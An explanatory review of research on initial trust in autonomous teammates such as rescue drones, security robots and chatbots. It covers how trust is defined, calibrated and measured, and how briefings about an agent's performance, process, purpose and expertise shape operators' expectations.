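# Initial trust in autonomous teammates: how it depends on designers, engineers and organisations

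## Autonomous teammates, trust and calibration

An autonomous teammate is a machine that has its own role in a team with people. It may be an uncrewed aircraft that scouts ahead of a patrol, a warehouse robot, or a software agent with an account in the office chat. Its operators, the people who work with it, have to decide how much to let it do on its own and how much of what it reports to believe. They usually have expectations before the first day of work, because someone has briefed them, a colleague has complained about the previous model, or they have an opinion of the company that built the machine. Research on initial trust studies where these expectations come from, how well they match what the machine can do, and how they change once work begins.

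For example, a mountain-rescue coordinator might divide the search area into sectors and send a drone over one of them. The drone plans its own path, analyses its camera images, and reports whether anyone is there. The coordinator can accept the report and move on, or send people to search the sector on foot. If the coordinator accepts a wrong report that the sector is clear, nobody goes back for the person there.

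### What makes an agent a teammate

The usual criteria for a human-AI team come from a 2022 review by O'Neill and colleagues. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as requiring at least one human and one machine agent, humans who regard the agent as a separate entity with considerable power to decide for itself, and human and agent roles that depend on each other. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, counts 76 empirical studies that meet similar criteria.

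O'Neill and colleagues used a ten-step scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 to define how much power to decide counts as autonomy. On steps 1 to 4 the machine at most suggests options, which counts as no autonomy. On step 5 it carries out a suggestion once the human approves, and on step 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time; both count as partial autonomy. From step 7 upwards it acts first and informs the human afterwards, if at all, which counts as high autonomy. A drone that only streams video has no autonomy. If it proposes the next sector and waits for approval, it has partial autonomy, and if it picks sectors by itself and tells the coordinator later, it has high autonomy.

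Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare two machines that a pilot's life may depend on. Pilots accept an autopilot as readily as people press a button in a lift, because its function is rigid and easy to verify. The same pilots would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, which would require them to give up control in the belief that the drone would help when it mattered.

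Researchers disagree about whether current systems should be called "teammates". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to drop the word and build "supertools" that people control and answer for. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he argues that talk of teammates blurs responsibility and tempts designers to imitate human sociability. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, quotes a similar point from Sarkar, that nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer collaboration. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that machines could not be teammates. They required a teammate to share mental models and a goal with the others, put the group's needs before its own, see interdependence as a good thing, know and fulfil its role, and both give and receive trust. A drone would struggle to meet these requirements, partly because it has no needs of its own to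 set aside.

McCarthy reports the reply that these critics confuse the claim that a machine can work with people on interdependent tasks with the claim that it is as capable as a person. Search dogs work in rescue teams, though no one expects them to be as capable as their handlers. This reply seems right, but it doesn't address Shneiderman's worry about responsibility. Another camp would drop both words and measure how well the humans and machines perform together.

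Newer software agents fit the role condition more clearly than most drones do. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent with its own account in a team's chats, code repositories and shared documents. The team could give it the same access as a human colleague. Its developers also gave it a friendly persona so that people would treat it as a teammate. But treating an agent as a teammate is weak evidence of thinking well of it. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of students working with AI agents, those with a "supportive" agent rated it less helpful than students with a "cognitive" agent rated theirs, but used more teammate vocabulary in their spoken reflections. The difference was about one standard deviation (Hedges' g = 1.09), with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 2.12, so its true size could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

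### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust: the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. The agent can be any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf, so the definition applies whether or not the machine is called a teammate. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter. A coordinator who can see every corner of a sector does not need to trust a drone's report on it, and one who is running an exercise with nothing at stake has little to trust the drone with.

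Lee and See call trust an attitude to distinguish it from beliefs, intentions and behaviour. In the sequence they borrow from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the coordinator trusts the drone partly because they believe its camera picks up body heat. The coordinator therefore intends to skip the sectors it reports as clear, and does so unless the battery dies or a superior orders a ground search. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. Their definition is the most widely used in research on organisations.

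The drone's trustworthiness is how far it deserves the coordinator's trust for a given task in a given place, whatever the coordinator thinks. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) describes an experiment that changed people's trust in a robot without changing its trustworthiness. In an online search-and-rescue game, a human and a robot explored a building. After each round, the human decided whether to merge the robot's findings into the team's map or discard them, before seeing the robot's score. In one version the robot earned points in every round, but when it began to warn that it would do badly in the next one, the number of players who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. The result is preliminary and the groups were small.

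Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act, or acting on what it reports. Some researchers divide it further. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, use "compliance" for actively following a recommendation or an alarm, and "reliance" for leaving the machine alone when it gives neither. The coordinator complies by sending a party to the spot where the drone reports a person, and relies, in this narrow sense, by sending nobody to a sector it reports as clear. The two can change independently. After a string of false alarms, a coordinator may stop following up the drone's sightings but still accept its reports that a sector is clear. Lee and See use "reliance" to cover both, as the word usually does when it stands alone.

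### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the reasons for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and ability. For the drone, that means the people it has found and missed. Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the situation. A coordinator who knows that the drone looks for body heat can predict, without any record of past searches, that thick tree cover will cause trouble. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether the current use is one they intended. A drone designed to count deer may have an excellent record and a sound method but still be unsuitable for finding a lost child.

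These grounds correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another, although Kohn and colleagues note that integrity and benevolence apply less neatly to machines. People also infer one ground from another, guessing at performance from an account of the method, or at the method from the designers' aims. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds, but it can be fragile when it rests on only one. For example, a coordinator who knows only that the drone has a good record has no other reason to trust it after its first miss.

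Operators can see for themselves how a machine performs once they start work. But according to Lee and See, whether they believe its purposes are good often depends on whether anyone has told them what its designers intended.

### Layers of trust

A coordinator's trust in the drone on a particular night comes from more than one source. Hoff and Bashir (2015) proposed a three-layer model of trust, which Okamura and Yamada (2020) summarise in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*.

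*Dispositional trust* is a person's overall tendency to trust machines. It differs from gullibility. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Disposition matters most when a person has little other information about a machine, and less as they gain experience working with it.

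*Situational trust* depends on the circumstances and on the operator's state at the time. A coordinator may trust the same drone more on a calm afternoon than in sleet at three in the morning.

*Learned trust* comes from knowledge of the system. Hoff and Bashir divide it according to when it forms. Initial learned trust is the trust the coordinator has before the first flight, based on briefings, reputation and experience with other drones. Dynamic learned trust forms during the work, as reports turn out right or wrong.

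### Calibration

Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Okamura and Yamada express both as probabilities. P_auto is the probability that the agent does a task successfully, and P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto. Trust is calibrated when the two are equal. Overtrust means P_trust > P_auto, and undertrust means P_trust < P_auto. This definition leaves out part of trust because it reduces an attitude to a single belief about success, but it lets researchers count errors of trust.

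How much an error matters depends on the alternative. Okamura and Yamada therefore add P_man, the probability that the human succeeds without the agent, and the human's estimate of P_man, which reflects self-confidence. Suppose walkers judge 85% of sectors correctly, and the coordinator knows this, while the drone judges 95% of sectors correctly on open moor and 65% in woodland. The coordinator picks whichever option seems more likely to succeed. With these invented figures, errors have the following effects.

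| Ground | P_auto | P_trust | Coordinator's choice | Sectors wrong per 100 | Sectors wrong per 100 with the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodland | 0.65 | 0.90 | Accept the drone's reports | 35 | 15 |
| Open moor | 0.95 | 0.60 | Send walkers | 15 | 5 |
| Open moor | 0.95 | 0.88 | Accept the drone's reports | 5 | 15 |

Overtrust in the woods causes twenty extra errors, some of which may leave people on the hill. Severe undertrust on the moor causes ten extra errors and a hundred sectors of needless walking. The milder undertrust, at 0.88, does no harm because the coordinator still makes the right choice. For this reason Okamura and Yamada use a stricter definition, under which overtrust occurs only if users rate the agent above themselves when it is in fact worse, and undertrust only in the reverse case. This definition can also give odd results. A coordinator who knows exactly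 how poor the drone is in woodland, but wrongly thinks that walkers do even worse, will accept its reports and count as overtrusting it, even though the mistake is about the walkers.

Averages can mislead too. If half the ground is moor and half is woodland, the drone is right 80% of the time overall. A coordinator who expects 80% everywhere is right about the average but overtrusts the drone in woodland and undertrusts it on the moor. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks specificity. A single success rate also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed people. If ten sectors in a hundred have someone in them, a drone that always reports "clear" is right 90% of the time but misses every person.

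Both errors have occurred in real operations. Lee and See describe how the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed and the crew did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The first kind of failure is usually called misuse, which overtrust encourages, and the second is called disuse, which results from undertrust.

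Good calibration alone does not determine when to rely on an agent. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that it may make sense for people to rely on an agent that is worse at a task than they are, if that frees them for something more important. With two hours of daylight and forty sectors left, the coordinator may be right to let the drone search the woods.

### How researchers measure trust

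Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of trust in automation, most of them questionnaires or records of behaviour, with a few physiological ones such as heart rate. The most frequently used published questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist by Jian and colleagues (2000), which covers both trust and distrust. Later work has found that it is biased towards positive answers. Researchers even more commonly make up a scale for a single study, often with one question such as "how much do you trust this system?", which makes results hard to compare.

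Behavioural measures count how often people follow the machine's advice, leave it in charge, check its work or take over. Okamura and Yamada inferred overtrust from choices alone. Their 116 participants steered a simulated drone along a road and decided at each checkpoint whether to let it look for potholes or inspect the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75% of the time on average. They counted participants as overtrusting if they chose the automatic inspection at least twice within three checkpoints when it was the worse option. Participants who received no warning kept choosing it, even though an on-screen gauge showed its reliability throughout. They may have trusted it too much, or they may have preferred one click to the work of inspecting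 a picture, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

That ambiguity is one reason why questionnaires and behaviour disagree. A coordinator with no walkers left to check a drone's reports will accept them all, even if they think the drone is poor. Another may think highly of the drone and still send walkers, because a child is missing and they can't risk an error. Kohn and colleagues list workload, risk and self-confidence among the things besides trust that affect behaviour. Questionnaires also have faults, because people answer them from memory and may not know their own attitude well. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a study by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. Their reported trust differed so much from their behaviour that the researchers named the gap the "trust reliance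 paradox". Researchers have fewer ways to measure trust before first use, because a coordinator who has never flown the drone has no record of relying on it.

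## Initial trust and what it is not

Initial trust is an operator's trust in a particular agent after hearing of it and before working with it. For the coordinator of a search team that is getting a drone, it begins when they learn about the drone and ends when the two first work together. In between, it can rise and fall several times as the coordinator reads the manual, sits through a briefing, or hears complaints about the drone in the canteen.

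### Neighbouring ideas

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, and it exists before they hear about the drone. To separate it from initial trust, a researcher can describe two drones to the same coordinator. If the coordinator trusts one more than the other, disposition can't explain the difference. With only one drone, a high score may come from someone who would rate any machine highly.

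Initial trust also differs from willingness to use an agent. *Trust in Technology* (McKnight, Carter and Clay, 2009) separates trusting beliefs, such as the belief that a technology has the right functions and works reliably, from trusting intention, which is a willingness to depend on it when things may go wrong. The two usually go together, but a coordinator who is short of walkers may be willing to use a drone they think is mediocre.

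Using the drone under orders is even weaker evidence of trust. If the incident commander tells the coordinator to send it up, the coordinator will do so whether or not they trust it. Their trust then shows only in the choices the order leaves to them, such as whether they quietly send two walkers over the same ground. The order may still change the coordinator's trust if they take it as a sign that the commander has checked the drone.

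Swift trust is harder to tell apart from initial trust. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) used the term for trust in temporary groups, where people have to judge quickly from whatever information they have. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* (Robert, Dennis and Hung, 2009) describes people making this judgement by putting a stranger into a category, such as a profession, and trusting the stranger about as much as they trust that category.

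Swift trust is about temporary teams that must start at once, whereas initial trust is about the lack of first-hand experience. A rescue team that orders a drone in January and first flies it in March has initial trust for two months, but not swift trust, because it is in no hurry. A coordinator who borrows a neighbouring team's drone at the roadside has both. Swift trust can also continue after the work begins. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues, 2024) examines how it holds up during a mission. In the study, 22 people searched a mock fire scene with two unfamiliar robots, and for half of them the robots stopped responding for three minutes.

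### Hard cases

A coordinator who flew the previous version of a drone has plenty of experience, but the machine has since changed. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, report a scheme by Marsh and Dibben that classes experience with the same machine and with a similar one as learned trust. The scheme therefore doesn't settle whether the coordinator's trust in the updated drone is initial. It is better to consider each behaviour separately. If the update changed only the battery, the coordinator's trust in the drone's "clear" reports still rests on experience of those reports. But if it replaced the image-analysis software, trust in the reports is initial again, however many hours the coordinator has flown. The coordinator may not notice this, because the drone looks the same as before.

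*Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, a study of websites by McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury, divides the period before a first transaction into two stages. In the introductory stage, a person has only second-hand information. The exploratory stage starts when the person first looks around the site. An operator who has seen only a demonstration video is still in the introductory stage. The operator sees the drone find somebody, but the maker chose the hillside, the weather and the take.

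Strictly speaking, trust reported after a hands-on demonstration isn't initial trust. Participants in the robot experiment filled in their "before" questionnaire after a supervised trial in which they called a robot over to help, so their answers already drew on a little experience.

An operator who knows a similar product from the same maker still has only initial trust in the new one. Milivojevic and colleagues call what people bring with them "imported information", and they include earlier dealings with a robot's provider. Some of this information is better evidence than the rest. For example, an operator judging whether a new drone will spot a walker under trees can draw on experience with an older drone that had the same thermal camera, but not on how friendly the maker's support line was.

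### How trust can exist without a history

Robert and colleagues point out that researchers kept finding high trust in new teams, although older theories of trust predict low trust. Strangers behaved similarly in a laboratory experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), where participants often passed money to a second person without any reason to expect some back. These findings conflict with the idea that trust grows out of experience, which implies that an operator with no experience should have very little of it.

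In 1998, McKnight, Cummings and Chervany proposed an explanation of initial trust between people who meet in organisations. Part of the explanation is disposition, which they divide into faith in humanity and trusting stance. Faith in humanity is the belief that other people are usually well-meaning and reliable. Someone with a trusting stance thinks they will get better results by treating people as reliable, whatever those people are really like, so they can trust strangers without believing that strangers are usually reliable.

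Initial trust also depends on beliefs about institutions. Situational normality is the belief that things will go well because the situation looks normal and well ordered. Structural assurance is the belief that they will go well because contracts, regulations or guarantees are in place. A patient may trust an unfamiliar surgeon partly because the clinic looks the way they expect a clinic to look, and partly because the law restricts who can operate.

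Categorisation and reputation then provide information about the particular person, but only second-hand. The patient knows that this stranger is a surgeon, and perhaps that a neighbour was happy with the surgeon's work. Such trust can be high but fragile, because first-hand facts can quickly replace the assumptions it is based on.

McKnight and colleagues tested much of this account in their website experiment with 343 students. The students imagined that their landlord wouldn't fix a broken air conditioner and that a friend had told them about a legal-advice site. The researchers told about half of them that one of the country's top fifty law firms ran the site. Some also heard that it carried a seal of approval from a privacy scheme or an association of trial lawyers. The students rated their trust, used the site, and rated it again.

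Before the visit, students whose disposition to trust was one standard deviation higher had trusting beliefs 0.25 standard deviations higher. The coefficients for belief in the web's safeguards and the line about the law firm were both 0.13. The seals had no detectable effect, and many students didn't know what the privacy seal meant. Trusting beliefs and willingness to depend on the site were strongly correlated, at 0.70, but each accounted for only about half the variation in the other.

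Together, the measured factors explained only 13% of the variation in students' trusting beliefs before they visited the site. After they had used it, adding their opinion of its quality raised the variation explained from 12% to 56%. Some of that increase may come from asking about quality and trust in the same sitting, since a student who liked the site would tend to rate both highly. Still, 13% is low for a theory of where initial trust comes from. Either something else made some students more trusting than others, or their answers were partly noise.

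### What carries over to machines

In 2009, McKnight and colleagues adapted the terms of the 1998 account to technology. These terms apply to the drone as follows.

| Part of the account | With a new colleague | With a new drone |
|---|---|---|
| General faith | People usually mean well and are reliable | Machines usually work |
| Trusting stance | It pays to treat people as reliable | It pays to treat machines as reliable |
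| Situational normality | The situation looks normal and well ordered | The operator feels comfortable using drones |
| Structural assurance | Contracts and regulations protect the team | Guarantees, support and safeguards protect the operator |
| Competence | The colleague has the skills | The drone has the functions |
| Predictability | The colleague behaves consistently | The drone operates consistently |
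| Benevolence | The colleague cares about the others | The drone provides adequate help |

Most of this works well enough, but "help" is a poor replacement for benevolence. The 2009 paper uses "help" to mean something like a help menu, and one of its examples of a technology is Microsoft Excel. A drone could have an excellent help menu and still avoid the riskiest ground because its maker wanted fewer crashes, which we would not call benevolent in a colleague.

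Friedman, Kahn and Howe went further in 2000, writing that "people trust people, not technology". On their view, to trust someone is to accept that their ill will could hurt you, and a machine has no will. McKnight and colleagues reply that patients trust a brain surgeon mainly for skill, since almost every surgeon means well, and that a machine can have the skill. This is a good answer about competence, but it leaves open what to do about intentions. Abbass and colleagues observe that when a machine fails, people call its producer untrustworthy, not the machine. So the coordinator's doubts about benevolence become doubts about the intentions of the people who built the drone, which are what Lee and See mean by purpose.

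Categorisation carries over only partly to autonomous teammates. A coordinator can class a drone by its type or maker, but people also tend to trust those they see as members of their own group, and a drone starts outside that group.

In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people to imagine working in a publishing team whose data analyst had left. Each participant then read a profile that described the replacement, Dawn, as either a human or an AI agent. The profiles were otherwise the same, and both mentioned accurate predictions and an award.

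On five-point scales, the AI scored lower than the human for trustworthiness (3.75 against 4.02) and for affective trust, which rests on emotional ties and a sense that the teammate cares (3.58 against 4.02). Cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, was almost the same for both (4.24 and 4.28). People therefore seem to believe in a machine's competence about as readily as a person's, at least when the description is very positive and they don't have to work with Dawn.

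### Too high or too low?

Researchers disagree about whether initial trust is usually too high or too low. Some think it is too high. Abbass and colleagues summarise experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in which people with no experience of an automated aid tended to assume that it was trustworthy, and relied on it even when their own judgement was better. Researchers call this tendency positivity bias. After some practice with the aid, people instead ignored it even when it outperformed them. They stopped doing so when they received continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own.

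A common explanation is that people believe automation should be perfect. A coordinator who believes this treats the drone's first miss as proof that it is broken, but would blame a walker's miss on a bad day. However, "should" can express either an expectation or a demand. Someone who expects the drone to be perfect will start with high trust, while someone who demands perfection but doubts that the drone can deliver it will start with low trust.

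*AI-teaming*, a review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), supports the first camp. It concludes that trust in AI teammates tends to decline because people overestimate them at first, whereas trust in human teams builds over time. It also reports that teams generally trust new human members more than new AI ones. These findings are compatible because the first compares trust in the AI with its actual performance, and the second compares it with trust in humans. Suppose the coordinator expects a new walker to be right 90% of the time and the drone 80%, and the drone is in fact right 65% of the time. The coordinator then trusts the drone less than the walker, but still more than its accuracy justifies.

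To tell whether initial trust was too high or too low, a researcher has to compare people's first expectation with the machine's actual performance. A later decline in trust does not prove that it started too high. Dzindolet's participants ended up trusting the aid less than its performance warranted, so part of their decline was an error.

The other camp points to trained sceptics, such as test pilots who began with too little trust in new automation. Test pilots differ from the people in most experiments because they look for failures as part of their job and could die from one. Georganta and Ulfert's participants were 24 years old on average, and about three quarters were students. Milivojevic and colleagues recruited 20 of their 22 participants from the public at a creative venue in Bristol, and 15 of the 22 had no experience with robots. Such people have few failures to remember, and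 nothing bad happens to them if they trust the wrong machine.

The machines may also differ, and an expectation that is too high for one can be too low for another. An experimenter who wants to study overtrust can build a mediocre aid. Engineers have usually done a lot of work on equipment before it reaches a pilot, so the same expectation is more likely to be too low for it.

None of these experiments gave the same machine, at the same stakes, to both novices and trained sceptics, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from training and how much from differences in the machines and stakes. But operators probably don't all start with the same error, and the claim that "people" overtrust new machines applies mostly to novices with little to lose.

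### Measuring trust before first use

Asking a coordinator how far they trust a drone they heard about ten minutes ago may create the opinion the question is meant to record. In the website experiment, McKnight and colleagues expected students to have trouble reporting a belief they had not properly formed, so they softened the questions before the visit with words like "probably" and "likely". This made the questions easier to answer, but it also meant that the scores before and after the visit came from differently worded questions.

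A coordinator who has rated their trust six out of seven may also feel bound to stand by that rating later. Researchers could check for this by waiting until after the first flight to ask half the operators, then comparing the two halves. A "don't know" box would also help, since a four out of seven can mean moderate trust or no opinion.

Some operators hide their opinion of an autonomous teammate. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, among the limits of questionnaires. Few people would want to report distrust of a drone on a form that goes to the manager who bought it.

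Researchers must also choose a questionnaire. *Trust in Technology* offers questions about functions and reliability, while Georganta and Ulfert used questions written for human teams. One is whether people can talk freely about their difficulties and know that teammates "will want to listen". Someone who gives an AI a low score on that question may just be describing software accurately. According to *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (2011), both kinds of question seem to work for technology, but it's unclear when to use each.

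Neither kind was designed for a machine teammate. A coordinator might want to know whether the drone will report a change of plan, which a question about its functions could easily miss. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines existing trust surveys because they may fail to measure what is specific to such teams. To address this gap, Milivojevic and colleagues added two questions to a standard 14-item scale, on whether the robots "act as part of the team" and "have integrity". However, Scharowski et al. (2025) note that researchers who write their own questions usually skip quality checks.

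*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found them equally sensitive to changes in trust, so the choice of measure may matter less than the above suggests. But initial trust is a starting level, and a scale that registers a drop after an error could still measure that level inaccurately.

Choices might be better evidence than ratings if they are about the agent. Georganta and Ulfert asked participants how their team should divide its tasks and counted a collective decision as the most trusting answer, but that answer has little to do with Dawn. For the drone, a researcher could have the coordinator plan the first search before the drone arrives, with enough walkers to cover every sector. The researcher could then count how many of the drone's sectors the coordinator also assigns walkers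 to check.

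## What operators are told about the agent

Before the coordinator plans a first search with the drone, someone describes it to them, perhaps in a manual, a briefing or a remark in the canteen. Much of the description will concern the drone's performance, process or purpose, the grounds of trust that Lee and See distinguish. Some of it may instead give the drone a status, by calling it an expert or a novice, or by ranking it above or below the people it works with.

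| Kind of statement | What it covers | What the coordinator might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How often the drone succeeds | "It found 17 of the 20 volunteers we hid on the moor." |
| Process | How it works | "It looks for body heat, so it struggles under thick trees." |
| Purpose | What its makers built it to do, and for whom | "They designed it for mountain rescue." |
| Status | Its standing as an adviser or team member | "It's our expert on night searches." |

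A coordinator can turn the performance statement into a rough estimate of P_auto, at least for open moor. The process statement includes a warning about woodland but no success rate. "Expert" is the vaguest description, because the coordinator has to guess how often an expert drone is right. Real descriptions usually mix these kinds of statement. Many experimental ones do too, which makes it hard to tell which part changed people's trust.

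### Performance and process

Khan and Buck (2019), in *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building*, reprint a 2018 experiment in which Jensen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of performance and process statements. They recruited 163 people online who had never operated a drone and asked them to imagine flying one for a law-enforcement agency that was hunting human traffickers. Everyone watched a video whose narrator explained what the drone was for. One group heard nothing more. A second group also heard that the system works well most of the time but may occasionally lose its picture or connection for a few seconds. A third group instead heard how sensors and on-board algorithms keep the drone stable, and that the operator can override it. The last group heard both additions.

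On a seven-point scale, the performance statement raised ratings of the drone's ability by 0.34 points. The process statement raised them by 0.37 and also raised ratings of the drone's integrity, such as whether it would keep its commitments, by 0.55. People who heard both statements rated its ability about 0.35 points higher than the control group did, so hearing both seems to have raised ability ratings no more than hearing one. These results are shaky, because their p-values were 0.03 or 0.04 and the researchers estimated 39 coefficients. About two of those would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if nothing had any effect.

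The narrator warned participants about errors but also reassured them that the system works well most of the time. The control group heard neither statement, so the reassurance alone could explain why the warned group gave higher ratings of ability. The drone was hypothetical and had no true reliability to compare the ratings with, so the experiment can't show whether either statement improved calibration.

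In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan controlled the reliability of an automated aid. Forty students looked at 400 X-ray images of luggage for four seconds each and decided whether there was a knife inside, as there was in a fifth of them. After each image the aid gave its verdict, then the student answered and learned whether they were right. The aid was right 70% of the time in one half of the experiment and 90% of the time in the other. One group knew only that they would have an automated aid. The other also received details of its development and functions, and learned that it was a new system that had yet to establish its credibility.

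The students with this background trusted the aid more, scoring 6.90 against 5.59 on the checklist by Jian and colleagues. When the aid was 70% reliable, they accepted 74% of its "no knife" verdicts, compared with 63% in the other group. At 90% reliability, there was no detectable difference between the groups in how many of these verdicts they accepted. Overall, the students with the background also accepted more "knife" verdicts, 62% against 55%, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.07).

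Madhavan concludes that the background led to more appropriate use of the aid, which seems only partly right. If the aid was equally accurate on bags with and without knives, then in 100 images the 70% version would flag 14 of the 20 knives and 24 of the 80 harmless bags, so only 37% of its "knife" verdicts would be right. It would clear 56 harmless bags and miss 6 knives, so 90% of its "no knife" verdicts would be right. It therefore makes sense to accept more of the "no knife" verdicts, but to accept more of the "knife" verdicts only if the student has also seen something suspicious or a missed knife is much worse than a needless search.

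The experiment also does not show how telling students that the aid was unproven affected their trust. The same students were also told how the aid worked, so the warning could have lowered their trust while the explanation raised it by more.

Process statements can also describe the source of an agent's advice. *Whose Wisdom?* (2025) examines people's snap judgements of decision aids that rely on either machine learning or the pooled opinions of a crowd, with small, medium or large amounts of data. People can mistake the amount of data for evidence of performance. A coordinator who hears that the drone's software was trained on two million images may expect it to work well in snow, even if every image shows summer grass.

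These experiments measured ratings or agreement with an aid, and trusting it too much harmed nobody. A driving-simulator experiment comes closer to a situation where too much trust could injure someone. Forty people took a 17-minute motorway trip in a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Some received introductory information meant to raise their trust, and the others received information meant to lower it. Both groups then faced the same three situations, one of which required them to take over to avoid an obstacle.

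Participants with the trust-raising introduction spent less time looking at the road and more time on a side task. They took back control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the other group, and six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. The sample is small, so the crash rates are imprecise. But crashes are better evidence than questionnaire ratings in one respect, because participants may give a higher rating to please the researcher but are unlikely to crash for that reason.

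### Purpose and stated intent

Jensen and colleagues told every participant the drone's purpose, so they couldn't measure what difference this information made. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) describes an experiment that varied a related kind of information, the robot's "stated social intent", or how it is supposed to treat people. The 320 participants watched a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot let in visitors whose credentials it could verify and told others to return to a checkpoint. It also used a non-lethal device on one of the three visitors, who was working with the researchers. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and gave each participant one of four accounts of its intent.

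Reliability affected both how trustworthy participants thought the robot was and how willing they were to be vulnerable to it, while stated intent affected only how trustworthy they thought it was. According to Lyons and colleagues, describing the robot as self-sacrificing led to higher ratings of benevolence and integrity than the other stated intents did. Some of this effect may arise because a person who has just read that a robot would sacrifice itself for others can rate its benevolence from the text, without forming any opinion of the robot.

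The follow-up is harder to explain this way. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) described a security robot to 340 people as having either benevolent or self-protective intent, and varied how much authority it had to make decisions. Benevolent intent increased trust this time, and it seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over whether to act on it. Repetition alone would have produced the same effect at every level of authority.

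This result also makes sense, because the drone's priorities can affect its choice of route. If it picks its own route, whether it enters a narrow gully in a crosswind may depend on whether its software is set to prioritise casualties or its own airframe. That setting hardly matters when the coordinator draws the route and the drone just flies it.

Ratings of a machine's benevolence may be judgements of its designer, though Lyons and colleagues think that as machines become more autonomous, people may begin to attribute intentions to the machines themselves. Either way, telling a coordinator that a drone "puts casualties first" helps them predict what it will do only if the statement describes a rule in the software, such as accepting a greater risk of crashing when the camera picks up body heat.

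A machine's purpose also influences people who will never operate it. PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018) found in *A Drone by Any Other Name* that public support for drones depended on what they were for, how trustworthy their users seemed, and how the researchers framed the description. The term used for the aircraft made no difference. However, the study measured opinions about whether drones should be used at all, and someone can favour rescue drones in general while doubting a particular one.

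Software agents allow a cleaner test, because researchers can describe the same program as having different motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), participants read that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then talked with it and received mental-health advice. One group of 160 people used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. Another 150 used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

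Afterwards the participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the chatbot was trustworthy.

| Motive they had read about | GPT-3 | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.13 | 1.83 |
| None | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 2.02 |

With GPT-3, the difference between the caring and manipulative descriptions was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a single statement about motives. With ELIZA, the description made no detectable difference. Participants said ELIZA was extremely repetitive and often made no sense, so they had little reason to wonder about its motives. A stated purpose may therefore matter only once the agent is good enough for people to take it seriously.

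GPT-3 is far behind current models, and the effect might not keep growing as agents improve. A more capable agent gives people more behaviour to interpret through what they were told, but also more evidence against a false description. Participants gave their ratings after the conversation, so the ratings reflect some experience with the agent as well as initial trust.

### Expert or novice

An adviser's pedigree is the expertise it is described as having. Research on the pedigree of automated aids is older than today's software agents, and much of it compares machines with human advisers.

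*Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (Madhavan, 2005) also used a luggage-screening task. Participants received advice from a human or an automated aid, described as either an expert or a novice. They depended more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" human. But when an "expert" machine made errors, they followed its advice significantly less than an "expert" human's. The "expert" label seems to have led participants to expect more of the machine than of the human, which fits the common belief that automation should be perfect.

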